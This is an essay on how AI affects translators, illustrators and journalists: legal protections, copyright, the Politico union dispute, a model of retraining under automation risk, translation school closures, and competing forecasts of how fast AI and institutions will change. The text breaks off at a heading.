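In cases that the United States government brings, federal law requires judges to use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available. The federal rules of evidence also require interpreters to swear or affirm that they will translate truly. German courts must call in an interpreter when a participant doesn't know German, and the interpreter must swear to translate faithfully and conscientiously. Both countries' rules are written for a person who can take an oath, so replacing interpreters with software would probably require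 new legislation.

The rules on written translation are looser, especially in America. The US immigration service accepts a translation from anyone, including a bilingual relative, who certifies that it is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. A German civil court can require a translator authorised by one of the federal states, and it then presumes that the certified translation is correct unless someone proves otherwise.

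Neither rule mentions machine drafts. If a certificate takes an hour to translate from scratch and ten minutes to check, five sixths of the paid hours could disappear without any change in the rules, even though an authorised translator would still have to sign each certificate. A 2024 American health care regulation explicitly allowed hospitals and insurers to use machine translation for critical documents, provided that a qualified human translator reviewed the result.

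Legislators have reasons other than average accuracy to keep people involved. *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* collected 14 replies, mostly from Finnish public bodies and professional associations, on why translators and interpreters are still needed. Respondents cited citizens' rights, data security and what would happen in an emergency. Many of these bodies employ or represent translators, so their support is unsurprising, but a defendant's right to understand a trial is a serious reason to be careful.

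How long a legal protection lasts depends partly on who can repeal it. In March 2025, President Trump revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. He could do this alone, without any improvement in machine translation. The law on court interpreters is harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it. Protection also depends on budgets, since a government can keep the rule but pay for fewer interpreters.

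### Copyright as a reason to hire a person

American copyright law protects only works with a human author, though it doesn't reserve any jobs for people. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for a man who had listed his machine as its only author. The Office says a prompt alone doesn't make someone the author of what AI produces, though people can copyright what they add or how they arrange it. In 2023, for example, it protected the text and layout of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney.

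A company that wants to stop others from copying its new cartoon mascot therefore has a good reason to hire an illustrator. That reason doesn't apply to a newsletter picture, because the company won't care who copies it once the newsletter is out. The rule also protects an illustrator less if she can start with an AI image and change it enough to own the copyright in her changes.

Copyright gives literary translators little protection against being replaced by AI. If a publisher uses AI to translate a recent novel, the translation may have no copyright, but the original novel does, so anyone who sold copies of the translation without permission would still infringe the novelist's rights. The publisher has more to lose with a classic whose copyright has expired, since rivals could reprint the AI translation freely.

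### Politico and the newsroom union

Politico's journalists used their union contract to make the company withdraw two AI tools. Their union, the PEN Guild, represents more than 225 people at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its 2024 contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools that could affect jobs, bargain over them in good faith and have a person oversee them.

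In 2024, Politico used an AI tool, Live Summaries, to cover the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Another tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, nobody edited the output of either tool, and both made factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the union contract by not giving proper notice. According to CWA, the guild's parent union, the arbitrator also found that using the tools without human oversight broke the contract. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries.

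The union won, but the contract doesn't reserve writing for people. Politico could introduce a similar tool by giving 60 days' notice, bargaining, and assigning an editor to check its work. The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A better system would weaken that argument, though Politico would still have to give the union notice and bargain.

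AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says 43 American newsroom agreements have AI clauses, but it gives no source. Even if the figure is right, a contract binds only the employer that signed it. RuntimeWire can publish unedited summaries of the next convention, and if readers switch to them, Politico may have to cut the jobs its contract was meant to protect. Most freelance translators and illustrators have no union contract. Their closest equivalent is a clause in someone else's contract, such as one in which an author insists on a human translator.

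### How small a premium market can be

Preferences for human work could fade as people get used to AI. Magazine readers in the 1890s complained about halftones, but engravers still lost their work. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in how much the label mattered to people who were more or less familiar with AI. That is mildly reassuring for writers, but the study compared people at one date, so it can't show how the same people will feel after another five years of AI stories.

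Preferences can also turn against AI. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that Pinterest let users filter out AI images after months of complaints, and that McDonald's withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement in the Netherlands. Some clothing, cookware and beauty brands now advertise that people make their content. If this becomes fashionable, illustrators will get more work, at least until the fashion changes.

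A lasting preference for human work may still support very few people. Suppose one client in ten continues to hire illustrators and pays 50% more. Spending on illustrators falls to 0.1 × 1.5, or 15% of what it was. To keep spending at the old level, those clients would have to pay ten times the old price. Similarly, vinyl records kept enough buyers to support some pressing plants, but not nearly enough to support all the old ones.

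### Will people buy more human work as machine work gets cheaper?

Imas expects that if AI makes most goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value because of who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and handmade goods. His model is American farming, which employed about 40% of the country's workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. As food got cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to people getting richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. He also points out that Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more machines and fewer people, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas.

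He adds that the desire for what others can't have is hard to satisfy, so demand for exclusive human work can keep growing long after people have enough of everything else. He claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that workers will keep their present share of national income. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for export.

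Philip Trammell, another economist, objected in a comment on the essay that AI will also speed up the invention of new things to buy. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because they have so many other things to buy. So what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once AI has made them rich. The objection seriously weakens Imas's case for the long run, but it matters less over the next few years, when most of the new products won't exist yet.

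Even if Imas is right, the new demand may go to other trades. He estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Most of these workers meet their customers in person, whereas the translator of a patient leaflet never meets its readers. His argument applies better to newspapers' live events than to their articles, and better to an illustrator's signed prints than to her packaging commissions. A translator could take up teaching, where demand may well grow, but she would have to learn a new job first.

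## How long repositioning takes and how long a niche lasts

Learning a new job takes time and money before it brings in income, and the work may be gone by then. Anyone choosing a niche therefore has to compare the adaptation lag, which is the time from deciding to move to working at full strength, with the niche lifetime, which is the time until machines take over the work. A niche that lasts five years may suit someone who can move in three months, but someone who needs a four-year degree would have at most a year left to earn back its cost and may lose money.

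### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a translator of brochures is considering a move to medical texts such as patient leaflets. She would need two years of study, costing £10,000 in fees and lost work, and would then earn £10,000 a year more than if she kept translating brochures. These figures are invented, and the model below is only an illustration.

Nobody can tell her when machines will take over medical translation, so the model treats it as a chance event with the same risk every year. If the yearly rate is *h*, the chance that the niche is still open after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), which falls quickly when *h* is large. If niches like this last ten years on average, *h* is 1/10.

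Later income is also worth less to her today. At a discount rate *r* of 5% a year, a pound that arrives in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) pounds now. Her extra yearly income *b*, received *t* years from now, is therefore worth *b* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*). The risk of automation, *h*, has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

If she could start today, all her future extra income would be worth *b*/(*r* + *h*). This is the standard formula for an income that never ends, with the interest rate raised from *r* to *r* + *h*. But she can't start for *L* years, which shrinks the total by a factor of e^(−(*r* + *h*)*L*), and she has to pay the cost of moving, *C*. So:

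value of moving = *b* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*L*) / (*r* + *h*) − *C*

The table uses her figures, in which *C* equals one year's extra income.

| Average niche lifetime | Time to move | Chance the niche is open on arrival | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | 82% | 4.9*b* | 3.9*b* |
| 10 years | 1 year | 90% | 5.7*b* | 4.7*b* |
| 2 years | 2 years | 37% | 0.6*b* | −0.4*b* |
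| 2 years | 1 year | 61% | 1.05*b* | 0.05*b* |

If the niche lasts ten years on average, she pays £10,000 for income worth about £49,000. If it lasts two, the income is worth about £6,000 and she loses money. Finishing the course in one year would raise that £6,000 to about £10,500, close to break-even. Finishing faster adds 73% to the income's value if the niche lasts two years but only 16% if it lasts ten, so people in short-lived niches gain proportionally more from moving quickly.

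With a two-year lag, she needs a niche that lasts about 2.7 years on average to get her money back. With a four-year lag, she needs four years, or just over six if the longer course also costs twice as much. These are averages, and a typical niche closes sooner. When the average lifetime is two years, half of niches close within 17 months.

She can also reduce the loss by paying in stages. Suppose she pays half now and half after a year, and drops out if machines have taken over medical translation by then. In the two-year case, this cuts her expected loss roughly in half, to a little under £2,000. A course she can leave halfway with something useful would be better still.

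### What the model leaves out

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is convenient but often wrong. Work protected by a law may be almost completely safe for years and then lose its protection on a date known in advance, while work protected by a weakness in the technology may get riskier each year as developers come closer to fixing it. The three trades provide too little evidence to estimate *h* reliably for either kind of work.

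Income usually continues for a while after machines take over. Accountants kept their jobs for decades after spreadsheets arrived, and a translator may keep loyal clients for a few years. But rates can start falling before machines do the work well, because clients use the prospect of automation to bargain. The value of *b* depends on what she would earn by staying. If brochure work is about to disappear, even a crowded and short-lived niche may be an improvement.

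The model assumes that a niche never reopens once machines take it over. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives some support for this. It proves that once giving a task entirely to AI is the cheapest option, it stays the cheapest, provided that AI's costs never rise, people's costs stay the same and switching between the two costs almost nothing. The paper counts the risk of mistakes as a cost, so a firm that discovers more mistakes than it expected, as Klarna did, may still hire people back.

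More seriously, one advance can close several niches at once. Suppose a translation agency splits its staff equally among subtitling, dubbing and interpreting, and each niche has an even chance of lasting three years. If the risks were independent, the agency would have a one-in-eight chance of losing all three in that time. But all three depend on recognising speech, so one big enough improvement in speech recognition could close them all, and the chance of that could be nearly one in two. Something similar happened to illustrators in March 2025, when a single OpenAI release was much better than earlier ones at lettering, making corrections and copying styles.

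Crowding lowers *b*. If so many translators move to medical texts that her extra income is a fifth of what she expected, that income would be worth slightly less than £10,000 even if the niche lasted ten years, and she would make a small loss. People who arrive early do better, which is another reason to prefer a short course.

### How long retraining takes

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) provides a benchmark for *L*. Levy Yeyati analysed about 90,000 periods of publicly funded training by Americans who had lost their jobs. The rate at which they completed their courses and had work soon afterwards was 1.26 a year, which implies an average time of about nine and a half months. The average was just under nine months for people aged 20 to 34 and about eleven months for those aged 55 to 67.

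These figures probably understate the adaptation lag. They cover only the time from the start of a course to its end, leaving out the time most people take to choose a course and any time they need afterward to become good at the new job. A new interpreter may be in work within nine months but need several more years to build a list of clients. The people who enroll are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who loses a job.

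Finishing a course doesn't always lead to different work. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined 23 million records, mostly from 2017 to 2023, of people helped under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which funds most federal help for American job seekers. Each record covers one period of participation, so one person can have several. Only about 5% of participants received any retraining, and most of the others got lighter help, such as advice on finding a job.

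Jacobs and Canedy built a "Retrainability Index" that compares each person's work before and after the programme. Half of the score comes from the change in wages, a quarter from the change in routine mental work, such as entering data, and a quarter from the change in routine manual work, such as repeating one step on an assembly line. Scores run from −1 to 1. Someone who goes back to the same kind of job at the same pay scores 0, and a positive score means better pay, less routine work or both.

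The programme was supposed to help people move out of work threatened by automation, but it mostly helped them find jobs much like their last ones. In a random tenth of the records, the median score was 0.01 and the average 0.05, and nearly all of that small improvement came from wages. The average change in each kind of routine work was 0.01, and the median was zero. Where the records included enough information, 27% of participants had returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

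Even these results are probably too favourable. The index requires wages and an occupation both before and after the programme, so it excludes people who dropped out or finished without finding work. Jacobs and Canedy accept that this almost certainly biases the scores upward. The requirement also left fewer than 23,000 usable records in the random tenth. Some of the wage gains may have nothing to do with the programme, since people often seek help when their earnings are unusually low and would have recovered somewhat anyway. For people who changed industry, the scores could instead be too low, because their pay often starts low and grows for years, but the records stop after one year.

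The index also covers an older kind of automation, that of routine work. A warehouse clerk who retrains as a paralegal would score well for leaving routine work, but would be moving toward work with the kinds of documents that language models handle best. Jacobs and Canedy chose to measure routine work because AI had barely affected jobs in most of the years they studied. They cite research on AI by Hyman and colleagues, which found a wage penalty for participants who aimed for jobs that use a lot of it.

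About 84% of the participants were unemployed when they joined, so a translator with twenty years of clients may do much better. But the records show that the model should also include the chance of reaching the niche at all. If only three in four of those who pay for the course ever work in medical translation, the two-year niche with a one-year lag goes from roughly breaking even to losing about £2,000.

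Apprenticeships and other programmes run with employers had the best results, although the people who got into them may already have had better prospects. Apprentices start the new job on the first day, so they have some income during the lag and know that at least one employer wants them. Apprenticeships made up 2% of training under the law in 2023–24.

### Two translation schools that ran out of time

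Translators who want to move into interpreting usually need to train at a school, and two of the best-known schools have announced closures since 2025.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, tried to reposition. Its owner, Middlebury College, began a four-year rescue plan in spring 2024. According to Monterey County Now, the institute prepared five new programmes, including one in translation and interpretation for executives and diplomats. That programme was aimed at the top of the market, where misunderstandings do the most harm and clients can afford a person. In August 2025, little more than a year into the plan, Middlebury's president, Ian Baucom, announced that the institute would end its residential degrees by June 2027 (*Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*).

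The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* that many observers blamed AI for the closure. Baucom, who did not mention AI, called it a financial decision and described fifteen years of fluctuating enrolment, followed by a steep fall after the pandemic. The institute also taught international policy and other subjects, which AI translation can hardly have harmed. But its dean told Marketplace (2025) that many potential students expected fewer of the jobs it trained people for, and that cuts at the US State Department hadn't helped. Fear of AI could have kept students away from the translation courses before AI had taken much of the work, though nobody has measured how many.

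In August 2026, Soka University of America agreed to buy the campus and continue eight in-person and three online programmes, Middlebury announced. Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* lists a degree in translation and interpretation between Chinese and English, starting in autumn 2027. The Spanish degree covers interpretation only. The course for diplomats and executives has also survived, but its students need an employer to pay for it, which is a sensible test of demand for its graduates.

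Bar-Ilan University's translation department, founded in 1972, was the only one in Israel to award degrees in the subject. The university's senate approved its closure on 12 May 2026. Israel Hayom's *AI won* (2026) reports that the department had reformed its curriculum to attract more students, but that AI's effects overtook the reform. The university gave AI as the main reason for the closure, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. Tel Aviv University and Beit Berl College still train translators, but they award a professional certificate, not a degree.

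Schools add their own adaptation lag to that of their students. If a school plans a two-year degree in spring 2024 and opens it in autumn 2025, the first graduates look for work in 2027. By then the plan is three years old, and the niche it was meant for may have changed completely. Certificates and short courses suit a fast-moving field better, because both the school and the student can change plans sooner. They are less useful for skills that take longer to learn, such as a conference interpreter's ability to listen and speak at the same time.

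Other schools are changing what they teach. Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, expects employers to want translators who also know another field. His school has agreed to train students jointly with a copyright company, so that they learn publishing and rights as well as translation. 樊 reports Peng's figure of about 6.9 million people working in translation in China, growing by 0.9% a year, so the trade these students are preparing for still exists. It is too early to tell whether learning both fields will get them jobs.

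### When many people have to move at once

One translator can treat the length of a course as fixed. But if millions of people need retraining in the same few years, they have to compete for places, and the closures at Monterey and Bar-Ilan show that the number of places can fall just as a trade comes under pressure. Levy Yeyati built his model to work out the effects of such a rush.

The model compares a slow and a fast transition that both end with machines doing the same 35% of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. The same number of workers eventually lose their jobs in both, but at the peak the slow transition displaces about 2.6% of the workforce a year and the fast one almost 9%.

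Displaced workers join a queue because the economy has only enough instructors, course places and advisers to move a limited number of them into new jobs each year. In the main scenario, the limit is about 2.6% of the workforce a year, the same as the peak rate in the slow transition. With almost no queue, a worker takes nine and a half months to move into a new job, as the training records imply. In the model, this rises to about a year when 1% of the workforce is waiting and to nearly four years when 10% is.

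Workers who get through retraining then enter the same sectors at the same time, which lowers wages there. In the model, a 10% increase in the number of workers in those sectors cuts their pay by about 6%. Those still waiting therefore face a longer wait for a lower-paid job, and some leave the labour force, perhaps for early retirement or a disability pension. In the slow transition, 8% of displaced workers leave permanently, compared with 26% in the fast one. If the economy can retrain only half as many people a year, those figures rise to 24% and 45%.

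For the translator, a rush raises *L* and lowers *b*, and it happens when fast progress has probably raised *h* as well. If a queue lengthened her move from two years to four, the niche with an average lifetime of two years would have only a 14% chance of still being open when she arrived.

Each displaced worker also lengthens the wait for everyone behind her in the queue. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later the cost is 0.46 years. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to count this cost, so it may automate at the worst moment even if waiting would be better for society.

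Faster adoption also brings the economy higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that speeding up is worth it for society only if the remaining gain from full adoption is at least 7.2% of labour productivity, counting the value people get from their time when they don't work, or 12% if only market output counts. He derives gains of about 4% and 9% from the OECD's low and high estimates for AI. The higher gain exceeds the 7.2% threshold but not the 12% one.

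### Which of these results depend on the calibration

The general result, that faster adoption makes the queue longer, follows from the assumption that retraining has a limit. It doesn't depend much on the numbers used in the model, but the percentages do. Levy Yeyati took the 8% in the slow transition from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers and adjusted the model to match it. The survey shows who was out of the labour force at the time, but not who had left for good.

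He acknowledges that nobody has measured how many people an economy can retrain in a year. The limit in his main scenario would be more than four million people a year in the United States. In the 2024 programme year, about 37,000 displaced workers received training under the federal law. Most people who change jobs do so without such a programme, so the real limit is far above 37,000, but it could be well below or well above four million. This gap in the evidence is very large, because halving the limit triples the share who leave in the slow transition, from 8% to 24%.

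The break-even gain of 7.2% is less sensitive to some assumptions. It stays between about 6.5% and 8% if training capacity grows by 5% a year, if wages in the receiving sectors fall less, or if the queue follows a different formula. But it drops to 3.8% if machines eventually do 25% of work instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if they do 45%. It also ranges from 6.1% to 9.5% depending on how much people value time without a job. Most of these checks don't cover the 26% of workers who leave, so the 26% is best read as an example of how large the effect could be.

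### What employers do when they learn of the risk

Workers would have more time to move if employers acted as soon as they learned that a job was at risk. An experiment with German tax advisers suggests that employers do act, but mostly by training their existing staff. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, analysed answers from 1,736 respondents, mostly heads of small firms, between November 2024 and April 2025. They first asked respondents what share of the work in four tax occupations they thought machines could already do. They then showed a randomly chosen three quarters of them some or all of a German government research institute's estimates of that share: 100% of the core tasks for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

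Almost all respondents had guessed lower than the estimates, which was nearly inevitable for tax clerks because their estimate was close to 100%. Respondents who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nearly all of them were advisers, and they changed their minds more about clerks and assistants than about advisers, so people seem to find it easier to believe that machines can do somebody else's job.

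The firms' hiring and firing plans for the next three years did not change detectably, nor did the number of vacancies they advertised. The share planning further training for staff rose by about 5 points, from 76%. More firms also expected new tasks to matter, especially prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems), where the share rose by nearly 5 points, and work with legal software. They expected profits to grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points but wages by only an extra 0.3, so workers may not get much of the benefit when their employer finds a good niche.

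German tax advice is an unusually protected trade. In 2023 there were more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so few firms wanted to let clerks go. The law reserves many filings for licensed advisers, and a government schedule sets many of the fees, so a firm that works faster can take more clients without cutting its prices. Many respondents also said that clients want to talk to a person, including clients who come only once a year. A translation agency that charges market prices, in a field where many translators are looking for work, might react to the same information by cutting jobs.

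A big advantage of training people in their current jobs is that it is quick. A clerk can learn to check an AI system's output in weeks while keeping her salary. But her new task may not last. Prompt engineering, for example, could be one of the shorter-lived niches, because AI systems have needed less careful instructions as they improved. The information also made respondents more likely to say they would change occupation. A common next step for a German tax adviser is to qualify as an auditor. The qualification is demanding, and by the institute's estimates it would move her from work that is 62% automatable to work that is 57% automatable.

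### Investing in skills while AI improves

Firms also have to decide how much to let people practise work that AI already does better, because skills fade without practice. After hospitals introduced AI that helps find growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite this result and use a mathematical model to ask when a firm should pay to prevent such a loss.

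Suppose an agency can translate 100 pages a day with AI, while a person working alone manages 60. The agency then produces 40 fewer pages for every day of practice without AI. If the system fails on ten days a year, and a translator who has kept in practice can do 60 pages on those days instead of the 30 she would manage out of practice, her skill saves 300 pages. That saving justifies up to seven and a half days of practice a year. If the system improves and fails on only two days, it justifies up to a day and a half. A firm that cares only about having a fallback will therefore let its people's skills fade as AI gets more reliable, which can be rational.

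Singh and colleagues separate reliability, which is how often the AI works, from capability, which is how good its output is when it does. In their model, greater reliability reduces the need for a fallback, but workers learn best from a system that usually works and sometimes fails, because it gives them good output to learn from and a reason to stay ready for failures. Greater capability gives workers more to learn but doesn't reduce the need for a fallback.

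Whom a firm trains depends on whether its workers can leave. If they can't, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to gain from it. If they can, a firm that can't compete on pay may offer practice to attract workers, because they want skills they can take elsewhere. Those skills are worth most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so the firm may give the practice to them and have the AI do the beginners' work.

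The model has only two periods and no data on actual firms, and it covers only workers whose output is below the AI's. But its prediction about beginners fits the accounts of translators in Quebec, some of whom had stopped taking students on placement. Missing that practice would also make later moves harder, because a beginner would have no old skill to take to a new niche and would have to start the next course from nothing. Some employers are trying to prevent this. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

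## What the cases show about institutions if AI progress is fast

Governments, courts, schools and regulators also have to decide how to respond as AI improves, and most of them move more slowly than a freelance illustrator can. How much this matters depends on whether slow organisations delay AI's effects. Some writers expect them to do so for decades, while others expect AI to improve so quickly that these organisations will fall far behind it.

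### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Researchers first have to invent a method. Companies then have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before they get much out of the products. Faster invention does little to speed up the other steps.

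Electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They then had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers, and each industry had to learn how by experiment.

Products also take longer to build where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but it had to happen on real roads, where safety limited how quickly testing could expand. Their development took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in most important work, so they think the economic effects will be gradual however fast AI methods improve.

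Translation doesn't fit this argument well, as the paper partly acknowledges. It cites translation as work where language models made a product almost trivial to build, and it lists translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses. So by its own account, at least one of the three trades was unusually easy for AI to reach.

Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that this way of thinking holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that anything a company achieves in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His precedent is programming. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they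 still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. That growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research, but it makes a huge difference once AI does about half.

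Suppose people do 99 units of research a year and AI does one. If human effort grows by 5% a year and AI's grows tenfold, the total rises by 14% in the first year and 84% in the second. In the third it rises more than fivefold, because AI now does most of the work. The tenfold rate is only an illustration, but any rate far above 5% eventually has the same effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computing to speed up most, and drug development less, because it needs slow experiments. People would still think at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their usual schedules. For comparison, they imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

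Their example of a fixed schedule comes from the Covid pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change in that month as now changes in ten months.

The two sides therefore agree that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slowness to delay AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to make worse decisions because they can't keep up. In the three trades, slow organisations delayed their own use of AI but could not stop others from using it. Newspapers took years to adopt language models, but readers could ask a chatbot on the day it came out. Illustrators on Pixiv mostly kept drawing by hand, while newcomers posted AI pictures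 beside theirs.

A court is harder to bypass, because a chatbot cannot grant a legally binding divorce. But people can use chatbots to file ten times as many claims, which the court will have to handle whether or not it has adopted AI itself. Institutions with a legal monopoly can therefore control how quickly they automate their own work, but not how quickly AI changes the work that reaches them.

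### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon for software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how quickly even a specialist's forecast can go out of date. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, more than half of the progress she had expected for the year happened within seven weeks.

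The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. The rate of growth is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the trend but has not been tested.

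METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

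This report strongly influenced the *AI 2027* team, whose April 2025 scenario has AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

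AI Futures Project's earlier predictions overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, it had expected a score of 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of the year, and the best model got 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The group graded itself, and another way of averaging the same predictions gives 75%, but few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade.

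The forecasters also pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. A school planning a four-year degree can't rely on a date that moves this much, but it can't safely ignore the possibility of automation either.

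There is also good evidence on the other side. Newsroom America explains that developers can train models efficiently on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but that this is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Public bodies do both kinds of work. A drug regulator can check at once whether an application is complete, but may not know for ten years whether it was right to approve the drug.

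### What carries over from the three trades

The clearest lesson for public bodies is that they may base decisions on outdated models. Cotra follows these measurements for her job at METR, yet her forecast looked too low after seven weeks. A ministry that tests a chatbot in spring, writes guidance over the summer and publishes it in the autumn will probably do worse.

Training is also slow to adjust in other professions, because their schools have to plan courses as far ahead as the translation schools did. A government that wants more nurses or judges has to commit even earlier.

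Public bodies also announce that people will keep doing certain work. A welfare agency may keep human caseworkers because software can't assess a family with complicated circumstances. Once software can, the agency will need another reason to keep them, such as a claimant's right to have a person decide their case.

But the three trades are a poor guide to how soon AI will affect courts and regulators. AI is likely to reach the trades early because they deliver most of their work as files, few rules restrict who may do it, and many of the workers are freelancers whom clients can stop hiring between orders. Courts and regulators should have longer, because they have legal powers that a model does not gain by doing the job well.

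Institutions also need longer to change. An illustrator can change what she offers in an afternoon, while a court may need a new law, a budget and a year of training. A court that has five times as long as an illustrator before AI affects its work is no safer than she is if it also takes five times as long to change.

Lessons from rich countries may not apply elsewhere. Murugan and colleagues report that office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, and they warn against basing policy everywhere on American or European labour markets. AI can also affect a country through jobs abroad. Money that workers send home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's economy, so Tajiks could lose much of their income to automation in Moscow, where their government has no authority.

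### How long laws take to start

Recent American AI laws give a rough idea of how slowly institutions act after they have decided what to do. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law that requires yearly independent audits of such developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

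The table compares these delays with the union dispute at Politico. The last two columns show how many times longer AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) would become over each period if it doubled every seven months or every four.

| Process | Dates | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from signature to effect | December 2025 to January 2027 | About 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
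| Politico dispute, from grievance to ruling | August 2024 to November 2025 | About 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| Illinois law, from signature to audits | July 2026 to 2028 | At least 17 months | 5.4 times | 19 times |

At the faster rate, if a model could do a two-hour task when the Illinois governor signed the law, its successors could do a 38-hour task by the time auditors arrived. The law may still be current then, because the duty to have an auditor applies to whatever models a company has. A law that listed the abilities of 2026 models would go out of date much sooner. Some of the delay is useful, since companies need time to comply and there may be few qualified auditors.

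Once the rules are in force, they can work quickly. The RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the reporting system takes about a year to set up. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue for preparing early, because some institutions are too slow to create during a crisis.

### Choosing a safe niche

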